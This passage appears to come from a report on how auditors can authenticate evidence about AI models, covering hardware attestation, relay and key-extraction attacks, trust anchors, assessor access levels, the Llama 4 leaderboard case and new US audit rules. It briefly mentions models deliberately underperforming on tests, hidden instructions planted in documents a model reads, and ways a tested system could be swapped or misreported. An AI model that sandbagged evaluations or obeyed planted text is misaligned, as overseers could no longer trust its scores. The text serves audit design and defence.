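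The design requires everyone to trust the hardware vendor. In the prototype this is Amazon, which also operates the cloud. The provider could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each recipient can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts the weights at greater risk, since one broken TEE is enough to leak them. The protocol does not protect against someone blocking the service, or against users who extract information about the model through their prompts. The published description also omits the replay protection that a real system would need.

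Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with the preparation attestation as evidence that the audit is "a valid approximation". The attestation proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In their results, the full model on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the compressed one, though it also had a different context size. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the audit might have understated it.

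### Attesting more than a test score

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) overcomes the lack of a GPU by combining a TEE on an Intel processor with an H100. The attestation for a test covers the hashes of the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It also includes the GPU's own attestation. Running all 57 subjects of MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.9 minutes, including about 12 seconds for attestation. Attestation took about a minute when the test data stayed on disk instead of in protected memory. The comparison runs were also inside a TEE, so the attestation times leave out any time the TEE itself adds.

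Attesting a single answer adds a relatively large delay because the system has to hash all the weights first. With the same model, one answer took 43 seconds with attestation and 15 without. In a session of 50 questions, attestation raised the total only from 227 to 256 seconds.

PAL\*M can also attest how a model was made, for example that training with certain data and settings produced it. Training data may be too large for protected memory, so it stays on disk, where the operator could change a record after it was hashed. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when training reads it. Training reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. In a small example with the prime 7, records with hashes 3, 5 and 4 multiply to 60, which leaves a remainder of 4 in any order. If the operator swaps the record with hash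 5 for one with hash 6, the remainder is 2. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the operator cannot exchange two records unnoticed. In a training run of nearly seven hours with a small model, this added about 24 minutes.

Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes how such attestations could support model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models. Separate attestations would cover the make-up of the training data, the training, the fine-tuning and the testing. An auditor can connect them only if the hashes match. Developers usually process data before training on it, so the hash of the original dataset differs from that of the data used in training. PAL\*M links the two hashes by adding an attestation of the processing.

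A complete chain would show which data went into a model and what score the model got on a test. The auditor would still have to decide whether the data was suitable and the test was meaningful.

### Which code ran, and does it test the right thing?

A developer could write a test program that prints "98%" without ever loading the model. A TEE would run it, measure it correctly and sign the result. An auditor would notice the problem immediately on reading the program, but couldn't detect it from the hash alone. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes TEEs for services that pass requests to language models, states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". According to Imamura, researchers had already identified this problem in 2004.

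Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, separate two doubts that are easy to confuse. One is whether an output really came from running a given program on a given input, which a TEE can address. The other is whether the program does what people wanted it to do. For an AI audit, the second doubt can remain even after someone has read every line of the test:

- The model may have seen the test questions during training.
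- The questions may not measure the danger that the auditor cares about.
- The model may deliberately perform worse during tests, a risk that Schnabl and colleagues mention. The attestation would then certify a genuine but misleading score.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, accepts the same limit for a system in which a language model helps a public agency score grant applications. The attestation shows which model, scoring rubric and input the agency used, but not that the evaluation was fair. Software outside the TEE first strips each application of hidden text, which applicants might use to give the model instructions. The system records hashes of the original and cleaned versions, so someone with the original file could repeat the cleaning and compare the result, but the TEE's signature does not show that the agency did it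 correctly. Likewise, if a developer filters test data before an attested test, the attestation does not show that the filtering was done correctly.

Even if the test is sound, a developer could submit a cautious model for the audit and deploy a different one to the public, and the audit's attestation would remain valid. The third step of Attestable Audits prevents this for users who check the attestation in each session. Imamura describes a similar approach, in which an open-source server inside a TEE hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its own attestation. The auditor can inspect the server's code, and so doesn't have to rely on the developer for the hash.

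The same weights may also behave differently under other settings. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama at low "temperatures" of 0.1 to 0.3, which make a model's answers less varied. A public service might use a higher temperature, different standing instructions or an extra filter. The auditor would also need evidence about these before applying the test score to the service.

### Inspecting private code inside a TEE

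If the developer keeps the software secret, the auditor cannot read it to find out what a hash stands for. Imamura proposes letting a public auditing program read it inside a TEE instead. The proposal builds on earlier work on "attestable builds", in which a TEE turns source code into a finished program. The recipient combines three signed statements:

- Source code with hash *s*, built with settings *c*, produced a program with measurement *m*.
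- Source code with hash *s*, intended for settings *c*, received verdict *v* from the auditing program.
- The machine is now running a program with measurement *m*.

By matching *s*, *c* and *m*, the recipient learns that the running program came from source code with verdict *v*, without seeing the code. The build and auditing programs have to be public, or the same doubt would apply to them. Imamura's prototype covers only the second statement. It runs Bandit, a tool that looks for security flaws, on a Python script and signs the findings together with the script's hash.

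How much a verdict proves depends on how the program was checked. A formal proof can establish that a program has a precisely stated property, whereas automated testing with random inputs shows only that no failure occurred during the test. The verdict may also not cover code that the program later loads from elsewhere on the machine, and that code needs its own attestation.

Bandit searches for known patterns and could not judge whether a safety test is well designed. Two other proposals therefore use a language model as the inspector. In *πCreds* (2026), a model inside a TEE reads the code, and the TEE signs the findings along with the code's hash. In a demonstration on a toy web server, the model found a password-like key written into the code and a flaw that would let attackers manipulate the database. People could use these findings to decide whether to use the server without seeing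 its code. The paper warns that attacks on the language model could make it overlook flaws or leak private details. This risk matters here because the developer under inspection wrote the text that the model reads.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives the inspecting model tools to explore a whole collection of files, so it can answer questions such as whether the code implements the algorithm described in a paper. The model can be a small open-weight one that runs entirely inside the TEE, or a stronger one run by an outside company, which the developer then has to trust with some of the private material. If that company is a rival AI developer, the audited developer may insist on the small model, and the auditor then has to decide how much to trust that model's answers.

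## How does an auditor get a first key worth trusting?

To check a report that the developer signed, an auditor needs the developer's verification key. To check one that a TEE signed, the auditor needs the chip manufacturer's root key and must know which machine contains the chip. In both cases, someone the auditor trusts has to supply this information through a channel the developer cannot tamper with. This is hardest when the developer owns the machine, because manufacturers do not promise that a chip will protect its keys against physical attacks.

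### A genuine chip in the wrong machine

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate security chip that records which software a computer has started and signs the record. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, pointed out that the manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

Parno calls this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. Malware on the user's computer forwards the user's challenge to a second computer, which the attacker owns. That computer's TPM signs a correct report of approved software, and the malware passes the report back. The user concludes that their own computer is clean and types in secrets, which the malware collects.

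Parno models the situation in predicate logic, where c is a computer and t is a TPM:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PhysSecure(c) | c is physically secure |
| On(t, c) | t is in c |
| TrustedT(t) | t is trustworthy |
| TrustedC(c) | c is trustworthy |
| CompSaysOn(c, t) | c itself reports that it contains t |

Six axioms connect them:

1. If a trusted person says that c is physically secure, then PhysSecure(c).
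2. On(t, c) and not PhysSecure(c) → not TrustedT(t)
3. On(t, c) and PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t)
4. On(t, c) and TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c)
5. On(t, c) and not TrustedT(t) → not TrustedC(c)
6. CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

Axioms 2 and 3 hold because a TPM resists software attacks but not determined physical ones. Axiom 4 assumes that the user can rely on a trustworthy TPM to find out what software the computer is running.

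Let C be the user's computer, M the attacker's, and TPM-M the chip in M. The contradiction follows in five steps:

1. The user vouches for the physical security of C, so PhysSecure(C) by axiom 1.
2. Malware makes C report that it contains TPM-M, so On(TPM-M, C) by axiom 6.
3. TPM-M now appears to be in a secure computer, so TrustedT(TPM-M) by axiom 3 and TrustedC(C) by axiom 4.
4. In reality TPM-M is in M, which is not physically secure, so not TrustedT(TPM-M) by axiom 2.
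5. Since On(TPM-M, C) still stands from step 2, not TrustedC(C) by axiom 5.

C is therefore both trustworthy and untrustworthy. The error is in axiom 6, which assumes that the computer correctly reports which chip it contains. Parno keeps the other axioms because they define the problem.

Disconnecting C from the network does not help, because the attacker physically possesses M and can extract the private key from its chip. Malware that carries a copy of this key can answer the challenge without contacting M. Removing the malware first would be circular, since the purpose of the attestation was to find out whether C has any.

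### A direct connection or a trusted witness

Parno offers two replacements for axiom 6:

- **A physical channel:** HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c). The user reaches t through a secure hard-wired connection to the chip in c.
- **A person who vouches:** TrustedPerson(p) and PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c). Someone the user trusts says that t is in c.

Parno thinks the most secure option is a dedicated port that connects directly to the TPM, but manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector. An existing port such as USB is not enough, because software on the computer controls what a device plugged into that port can reach.

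For the other repair, the manufacturer could print a hash of the chip's key on the computer's case, as a barcode or a string of characters, and the user would compare it with the key in the attestation. Of the options that manufacturers could plausibly adopt, Parno prefers the string because it works with a simple checking device. But on a public machine, an attacker could cover the label with a false one. A third party could instead certify that a certain chip is in a certain computer. This needs no new hardware, but Parno objects that it "simply moves the problem", because the third party also has to find out which chip is in the computer.

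An auditor faces the same problem. Suppose an inspector visits the developer's data centre, examines server C and seals it. The developer keeps another server of the same type, M, in a workshop and has extracted its attestation key. The auditor later receives the statement "the model with hash H scored X on test T", signed with a TEE's key and accompanied by a valid certificate chain. The auditor has only the developer's word that the key belongs to the chip in C, and if it is M's key, the developer could have chosen any number for X.

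The inspector can prevent this by recording the identity of C's processor during the visit, either over a direct connection or from the manufacturer's label. Intel's attestation reports contain an identifier unique to the processor, so the auditor could reject reports from any other processor. The visit then provides the early authenticated channel that Maurer and Schmid's result requires.

### The right chip can answer for another machine

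A relay attack can fool even an auditor who knows the right key. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes this attack on public kiosks. The attacker swaps the genuine kiosk for an impostor, which forwards the user's challenge to the genuine kiosk and returns its answer, including the expected key. In an audit, the developer could likewise let sealed server C answer the challenge while another machine takes the test.

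One defence is to time the answer, since forwarding adds a delay. Parno had rejected this because a TPM took half a second or more to sign, with considerable variation, and light can circle the earth almost four times in half a second. Fink and colleagues proposed timing a long series of challenges with a smart card and comparing the total with earlier measurements under clean conditions. They calculated that 200 exchanges would reveal an extra delay of 0.82 milliseconds. An impostor would need a link of 14.8 gigabits per second to forward the required 1.5 megabytes or so within that time.

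At the time, such a link needed a cable that someone inspecting the kiosk would notice. Servers in an AI data centre already have faster links between them, so the method would not expose a relay between racks. Fink and colleagues timed the smart card and the TPM separately, without testing the complete path, and they expected false alarms. If the attacker has extracted the key, timing does not help, because the impostor can answer by itself.

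A remote auditor can do better by encrypting the test with a public key from the TEE's signed evidence, as in Cohere's service. An impostor then cannot read the test, as long as the private key stays in the TEE.

Designers easily get this link wrong, as recent failures show. Several products combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and produce the evidence while the two sides are still setting up the connection. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) identifies the core problem as tying evidence to a server that has not yet authenticated itself. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways of making the link during set-up and proves all of them insecure. A client can accept evidence from a different machine and send its secrets to an attacker, who needs no physical access.

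The company Cocos AI published a high-severity advisory in March 2026. Another company, Privasys, switched in September to attestation after set-up. In April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* traces related attacks on two protocols, one of them Intel's, to ambiguity about what "identity" means. An auditor should therefore specify whether a key has to identify a chip, a program or a company.

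### Who checks the auditor's device?

The auditor also needs a device to check the signatures. If that device contains malware, it can display "valid" for any report. A second device could check the first, but then the second would need checking too. *Turtles All The Way Down* (McCune, Perrig and colleagues, 2007) names this regress after the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. The paper gives the example of a bank that checks a customer's computer remotely. If the check fails, the bank cannot reliably tell the customer, because malware on that computer can show a success message instead.

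McCune and colleagues propose to end the regress with one small device that the user trusts without further proof. It would plug into a computer by cable and show a green or red light. Its program would be short enough for experts to examine in full, and the device would store no cryptographic secrets that a thief could use. The cable would show which computer the user is checking, although that computer could still relay the device's challenge to another computer.

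Someone still has to certify the device. It could be the manufacturer or a third party, but McCune and colleagues saw "no satisfactory answers to this question today". They also had no good way for a user to detect tampering. An audit firm is in a better position than a home user because it can buy several devices from different shops, examine some and lock up the rest.

The device also needs reference values, for which McCune and colleagues describe two sources:

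- **A trusted oracle** is a third party that supplies a list of known-good configurations. The device needs an authenticated channel to the oracle, which means that it needs a first key for the oracle as well.
- **A trusted first observation** treats whatever the device measures on its first visit as good and reports any later change. The device then has to tell a legitimate update from an attack.

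Neither is easy to maintain. If a computer has ten programs that can start in any order or not at all, there are nearly ten million possible sequences, and each gives a different value in a TPM's register. Legitimate updates are also frequent. Intel announced three rounds of security updates for its TEEs between May 2025 and February 2026, and each round can change the measurements on affected machines.

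For an AI audit, the oracle could be a public list of approved test programs that the auditor and other experts have read. Relying on a first observation works less well, because if the test program was already rigged on the first day, later checks would only show that it hasn't changed.

### Accepting the first key

The same idea applied to keys is called trust on first use. The recipient accepts the first key that arrives under a sender's name, stores it, and raises an alarm if a different key appears later. SSH, a common tool for logging in to remote computers, works this way.

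Suppose the auditor receives a report every month and stores the key that came with the January report. If an impostor first appears in May, the signature on the forged report does not match the stored key, and the auditor rejects it. If the impostor was already there in January, the auditor stores the false key and accepts every later forgery. To avoid detection, the impostor must also intercept every genuine report. If one gets through, the auditor sees that two keys are in use under the developer's name, but cannot tell which is false.

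Accepting the first key therefore lets the auditor check that all the reports come from holders of the same key, but not who those holders are. The auditor can establish that later. If the auditor and the developer meet in June and find that their copies of the key match, the reports since January are authentic too, as long as nobody has stolen the private key. If the copies differ, the auditor must discard all the reports. Trust on first use is thus a reasonable temporary measure, but the reports are not safe to act on until the auditor and the developer have compared keys.

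### Comparing the possible anchors

The auditor can choose among several trust anchors, which fail in different ways:

| Anchor | Who could make it fail | Main cost | How keys change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key handed over at a witnessed ceremony | all the witnesses on whom the auditor relies, acting together | travel and staff time | the old key signs the new one; after a theft, the parties meet again |
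| Hardware vendor's root key | the vendor, or anyone who has extracted a key from one genuine chip | very little for the auditor | the vendor certifies new chip keys; a new root has to reach every auditor |
| Several unrelated vendors | all the vendors together, or someone who has a key from each | a full test run for each vendor | each vendor renews its own |
| Public transparency log | the log's operator, together with any independent witnesses | little per entry, but someone has to watch the log | the developer adds an entry, and the old one stays visible |
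| Regulator or notary | one corrupt official, or a thief with the signing key | staff to identify each developer | the regulator revokes the old certificate and issues a new one |
| Auditor's own device | its manufacturer, or anyone who handles it unobserved | purchase, inspection and installation | the auditor replaces or resets it |

**A ceremony** establishes whose key it is. The developer's staff create the key pair in front of witnesses and read out the hash of the verification key (64 hexadecimal characters for a 256-bit hash). The auditor writes the hash down and can use it to check reports for years. If the auditor attends in person, the remaining risks are that the people or equipment in the room are not what they seem, and that someone later steals the private key.

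An auditor needs **a hardware vendor's root key** to check a TEE's signature, although the key does not identify which company made a statement. Vendors also have to renew trust after they find a flaw. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that Intel issues new certificates and verification data so that auditors can tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. However, a service that requests the verification data with default settings gets the new version only twelve months after Intel discloses the flaw, which is 10 February 2027 for the February 2026 round. Until then, an unrepaired machine can pass a default check, so an auditor should request the early version.

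Schnabl and colleagues noted that using systems from several unrelated vendors protects better against a false result but puts the weights at greater risk. If each of three vendors' systems has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance of a forged result on all three is about 0.01%, while the chance of a leak from at least one is 14%. The failures are unlikely to be independent if the developer owns all three machines. The Intel processor and NVIDIA GPU in PAL\*M don't provide this protection, because each attests to a different part of the same machine and the auditor has to rely on both.

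**A transparency log** makes false keys visible. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. In a log of four entries, the operator can prove that the third is included by supplying the hash of the fourth and the joint hash of the first two. Anyone can then combine these with the third entry to recompute the root. For a million entries, such a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that the operator has added entries since an earlier root without changing or removing any.

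The log does not show that a key belongs to the developer. If an impostor registers a key in the developer's name, the developer has to notice and object, so the auditor should wait a few days before relying on a new entry. A dishonest operator could also show the auditor one version of the log and the developer another. The auditor and developer can detect this by comparing roots over a channel the operator does not control, or by requiring independent witnesses to sign each root. The auditor also needs the right key for the log itself.

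**A regulator or notary** can act as a certificate authority. If 20 auditors each need the keys of 10 developers, that takes 30 set-ups instead of 200 handovers. Parno's objection still applies, since the regulator must identify each developer by some other means. The notary must also be independent of the party it vouches for. Intel calls its free checking service, Intel Trust Authority, a "neutral third-party verifier". The service is independent of cloud providers, but an auditor who uses it to check an Intel chip relies on Intel for both the chip and the verdict.

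With **its own device**, the auditor can check a signature without trusting the developer's equipment. The device can also store the keys that the auditor collected in person. But if the auditor leaves it in the developer's data centre, the developer can tamper with it between visits.

The best way to get the developer's verification key is probably a handover in person, followed by an entry in a public log. The handover takes little effort and establishes the developer's identity, while the log lets others use the same key and detect any attempt to replace it. Neither step identifies the machine that ran a test. For that, the auditor needs the vendor's root key and a record of the processor's identity that does not come from the developer.

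### When the developer owns the machine

In 2025, researchers used a physical attack to obtain attestation keys from fully updated machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company still considers such attacks out of scope.

A company that rents servers from a cloud provider may find this acceptable. The provider has physical access to the machines but has little to gain from attacking its customers, and would lose business if they found out. In an audit, the developer may own the machine and would also benefit from a false score. A machine that the developer can open is not physically secure against the developer, so by Parno's second axiom the auditor cannot trust its chip. Requiring the latest updates does not solve this, because the researchers' machines already had them.

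The attestation still has some value, because the developer would now have to attack the hardware to produce a false score, and the staff involved could later expose it. But the auditor then relies on the developer's fear of exposure as well as on the chip.

The auditor can avoid this by having the test run in someone else's data centre, but then needs evidence that it ran there. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that ordinary attestations show which code is running but not where. They compare two designs for what they call "proof of cloud", a cryptographic proof that the hardware is in a known provider's facility.

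They helped develop one of these, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines two roots of trust. The chip manufacturer vouches for the TEE, and the data centre's operator certifies a TPM in the same server. The auditor requests a signed report from both the TEE and the TPM. The two reports cover some of the same start-up measurements, so a report from a differently configured machine does not match.

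A dishonest tenant who controls the server's software could still try to combine a TEE report from one machine with a TPM report from another. On a server rented as a whole, DCEA prevents this as follows:

1. At start-up, the processor measures the server's basic software and records the result in the physical TPM.
2. The TPM releases a signing key only if these measurements have the expected values.
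3. The TEE includes a hash of the matching public key in its own signed report.
4. The auditor accepts the two reports only if the TPM's report carries a signature from that key.

Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel processors on Google's cloud and proved in a formal model that it prevents relays by someone who controls the software but not the hardware. The guarantee is weaker if the provider manages the server's software, because it then depends on the provider operating the system honestly.

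Neither root can replace the other. If the operator's certificates are false, the auditor has only an ordinary attestation, with no evidence of location. The design has no substitute for the chip manufacturer's keys if they fail, and it also assumes that nobody tampered with the server before it reached the data centre.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a simpler design, specified in a July 2026 draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). Each machine has an identifier that appears in its attestations. An issuer, such as the cloud provider, signs a statement that the machine with this identifier belongs to a named owner. The auditor checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation, and so learns the owner's name without relying on the machine to supply it. This is a version of Parno's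 repair in which a trusted person vouches. The auditor still needs a reason to trust the issuer, so the draft requires the recipient to obtain, out of band, the key that anchors this trust.

According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, Intel's design does not cover attacks by the software that manages the server, whereas DCEA does but is more complex to install. The simpler design may be enough where contracts already bind the companies involved. In an audit, whether it is enough depends on who those companies are. Google, for example, both develops AI models and certifies the virtual TPMs in its own cloud. If an auditor tested a Google model there, Google's certificate would confirm that the audited company had physical access to the machine.

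Both designs also depend on the provider's inventory being correct. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove a server from the data centre while its proof remains valid. In Intel's design, the software that creates the statements makes them valid for five years by default. If the operator issued one on 2 June 2026 and moved the server to the developer's workshop the next day, the statement would remain valid until June 2031. Nobody can revoke a single statement directly, though the issuer's certificate can be revoked. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old statement useless, but a dishonest operator would not perform one.

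Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and allow the issuer to be someone other than the owner. An auditor or regulator could therefore act as the issuer, inspect the server in person, and sign a statement that expires when the test ends. The auditor would still need to make sure that nobody opened or moved the server in the meantime, for example by having someone stay with it.

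## What do auditors of AI developers take on trust today?

Outside assessors of AI developers mostly work without attested hardware or inspections. They send test questions to a model over the developer's connection and read documents that the developer supplies. They take the developer's word that this is the model the public uses, that the logs are complete, and that the safeguards are configured as described. New rules will bring more audits but do not specify how auditors should authenticate the evidence. Financial auditors partly address this problem by asking a company's bank directly, but that can fail, as the collapse of the payments company Wirecard in 2020 showed.

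### What assessors receive

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of leading developers as of December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as an ordinary customer, sending prompts through an API (a connection for software) and reading the answers. A few had access before release or saw more, such as the model's written reasoning or internal documents. Access to a model's internals was very rare. Most assessments were done only once, and developers often updated their systems afterwards without letting assessors examine them again. Confidential contracts set the terms, and developers could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor published.

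An API connection is normally authenticated, so the assessor can be confident of talking to the developer's server. But the server decides which model answers, and the assessor sees only the name that the developer gives it. The other two assumptions are just as hard to check from outside:

| What the assessor accepts | What the assessor sees | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the deployed one | answers under the model's name | The developer connects the assessor to another version, or changes the public one a week later |
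| The logs are complete | the entries that the developer hands over | Someone left out failed tests or a whole training run |
| The safeguards are configured as described | a description, and which prompts the system refuses | The filters are stricter on the assessor's account than on a customer's |

These statements can be false without any dishonesty, for instance if an engineer connects the assessor to last month's version by mistake. The effect on the result can be large. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous prompts on the assessor's account but only 90% on a business customer's, an assessor who sends 500 such prompts sees about 5 get through, while the customer would get about 50 through with the same prompts.

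Some published assessments depend on the developer's statements. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning in some of the tests and answered questions about how it had trained the model, including whether training had taught the model to write reasoning that merely looked good. The answers made METR more confident in its assessment, but they were OpenAI's statements about itself. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

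In another 2025 case, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. A reviewer can test whether the report's reasoning is valid, but valid reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false conclusion. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for these tests, so the results revealed more about the models themselves than about the products people use.

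Outside experts also reviewed the safety work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. An assessor of such a model can compare file hashes to check that the public files are the ones that were tested. This check isn't possible for a model available only through an API, because there is no public file to hash.

All of these assessments improve on a developer's own report, which deserves little confidence. A developer that tests itself chooses the questions, decides how hard to probe, and can publish only the runs that went well. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. An outside assessor chooses the questions and scores the answers, but still relies on the developer to say which model it connected, so the result is no more reliable than that statement.

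The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, wrote in a report on its members' practices that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The paper that accompanied the launch grades audits by how much the auditor checks and how much the auditor assumes. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

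| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with some filters switched on or off; written statements from the company | that most of the company's statements are true | already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents, interviews | that the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | early to mid-2026 |
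| AAL-3, high | years; full access to all models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | that there is no sophisticated deception | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, hardware attestation | no material claim by the company | possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon.

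An AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit can catch mistakes and carelessness but is much less likely to catch intentional deception, which is the main difference between these levels and the higher ones. At AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues write, auditors take the company's representations "largely at face value". When AVERI launched, Fortune (2026) noted that AAL-1 resembles the outside evaluations AI companies already use.

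At AAL-2, the auditor addresses the first assumption in the earlier table by comparing statistical features of the tested model's answers with those of the deployed model's answers. The auditor also repeats a random sample of the company's internal tests. The chance that the sample includes a false result depends on how many there are. If a company reports 400 test results and the auditor repeats 20, the chance of including at least one false result is about 88% when 40 of the 400 are false, but only about 19% when 4 are. Sampling from the reported results also can't detect a 401st test that the company ran but didn't report.

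A secret model is harder to find than a false score. Suppose a developer has trained a more capable model, uses it only internally, and tells nobody outside. An AAL-1 auditor examines only one named system, so would not come across the secret one. An AAL-2 auditor sees records of how the company allocated its computing power, but Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things this level cannot detect. An AAL-3 auditor can account for the computing power closely enough to notice that a large amount is missing. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

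Most of the tools from the previous two sections appear only at the top of this scale. AAL-3 calls for logs whose origin the auditor can check cryptographically, and AAL-4 adds attested hardware and tamper-evident logs. Auditors at AAL-4 would also take apart some of the hardware to check for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This is a reasonable first step, since carelessness is probably more common than elaborate fraud and the higher levels did not yet exist. But an audit can meet the recommended standard and still miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state its level and its assumptions, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being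 true, for example because the developer has changed the model.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard

A case from April 2025 shows the risk of assuming that two models with the same name are the same model. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April and advertised its score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one.

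The model that earned this score was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. It gave long, chatty answers with many emojis. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement but released a different model for download. Users soon noticed that the two behaved differently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, updated its policies, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

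Meta had submitted the model, visitors had preferred its answers, and nobody had forged a vote or tampered with a message. The score was misleading only because readers applied it to another set of weights. A published hash of the ranked weights would have exposed the difference.

The discrepancy emerged within days because the released model's weights were public, so LMArena could test it without relying on Meta to choose the version. If Maverick had been available only through an API, LMArena could have repeated the test, but Meta would again have controlled which model answered, as developers usually do when someone assesses a closed model.

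### New demand for audits

Two recent measures will increase the number of audits. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

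1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

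On 3 December the White House announced the first dates. The six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committee to first meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

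The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. The four layers contain no rule about authenticating evidence, so an auditor could satisfy the third by reading documents that the developer had prepared.

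The second measure is an Illinois law of July 2026, the first in the United States to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on the later of 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls for meeting them.

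These rules are much more detailed than the accord's. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may impose security and confidentiality measures. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported that, to count as independent, an auditor could have no financial interest in the developer apart from a fee that did not depend on the result.

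| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | six companies that signed | large frontier developers |
| When | hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | annually, from 2028 at the earliest |
| What the auditor examines | whether the safety controls work | compliance with the law, and internal controls for compliance |
| Rules on independence | "independent", without a definition | limits on financial ties |
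| Auditor's access | not specified | all materials reasonably necessary |
| Method of authenticating evidence | none specified | none specified beyond general auditing standards |

The right to "necessary" materials helps an auditor who knows what to ask for, but it doesn't show that a log is complete or that a document existed before the audit began. The reference to auditing standards may help more, because auditors in other fields have long had to judge how reliable evidence is, and Illinois auditors could adopt their methods. They could reasonably treat it as a best practice to check that the tested model is the deployed one, although the law doesn't explicitly require this.

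Outsiders will also see less than the auditor, because the developer must publish the audit report but may redact it. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Regulators and the public may therefore have to trust both the auditor's judgement and the developer's redactions.

### Asking the bank directly

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company reports that it has €10 million in a bank account. The company can show a bank statement, but it could have forged or altered the document. Auditors therefore often ask the bank itself. Under the International Standards on Auditing, the procedure is called external confirmation, and the auditor keeps control of it throughout:

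1. The auditor decides which accounts to confirm and writes the request.
2. The company authorises the bank to answer.
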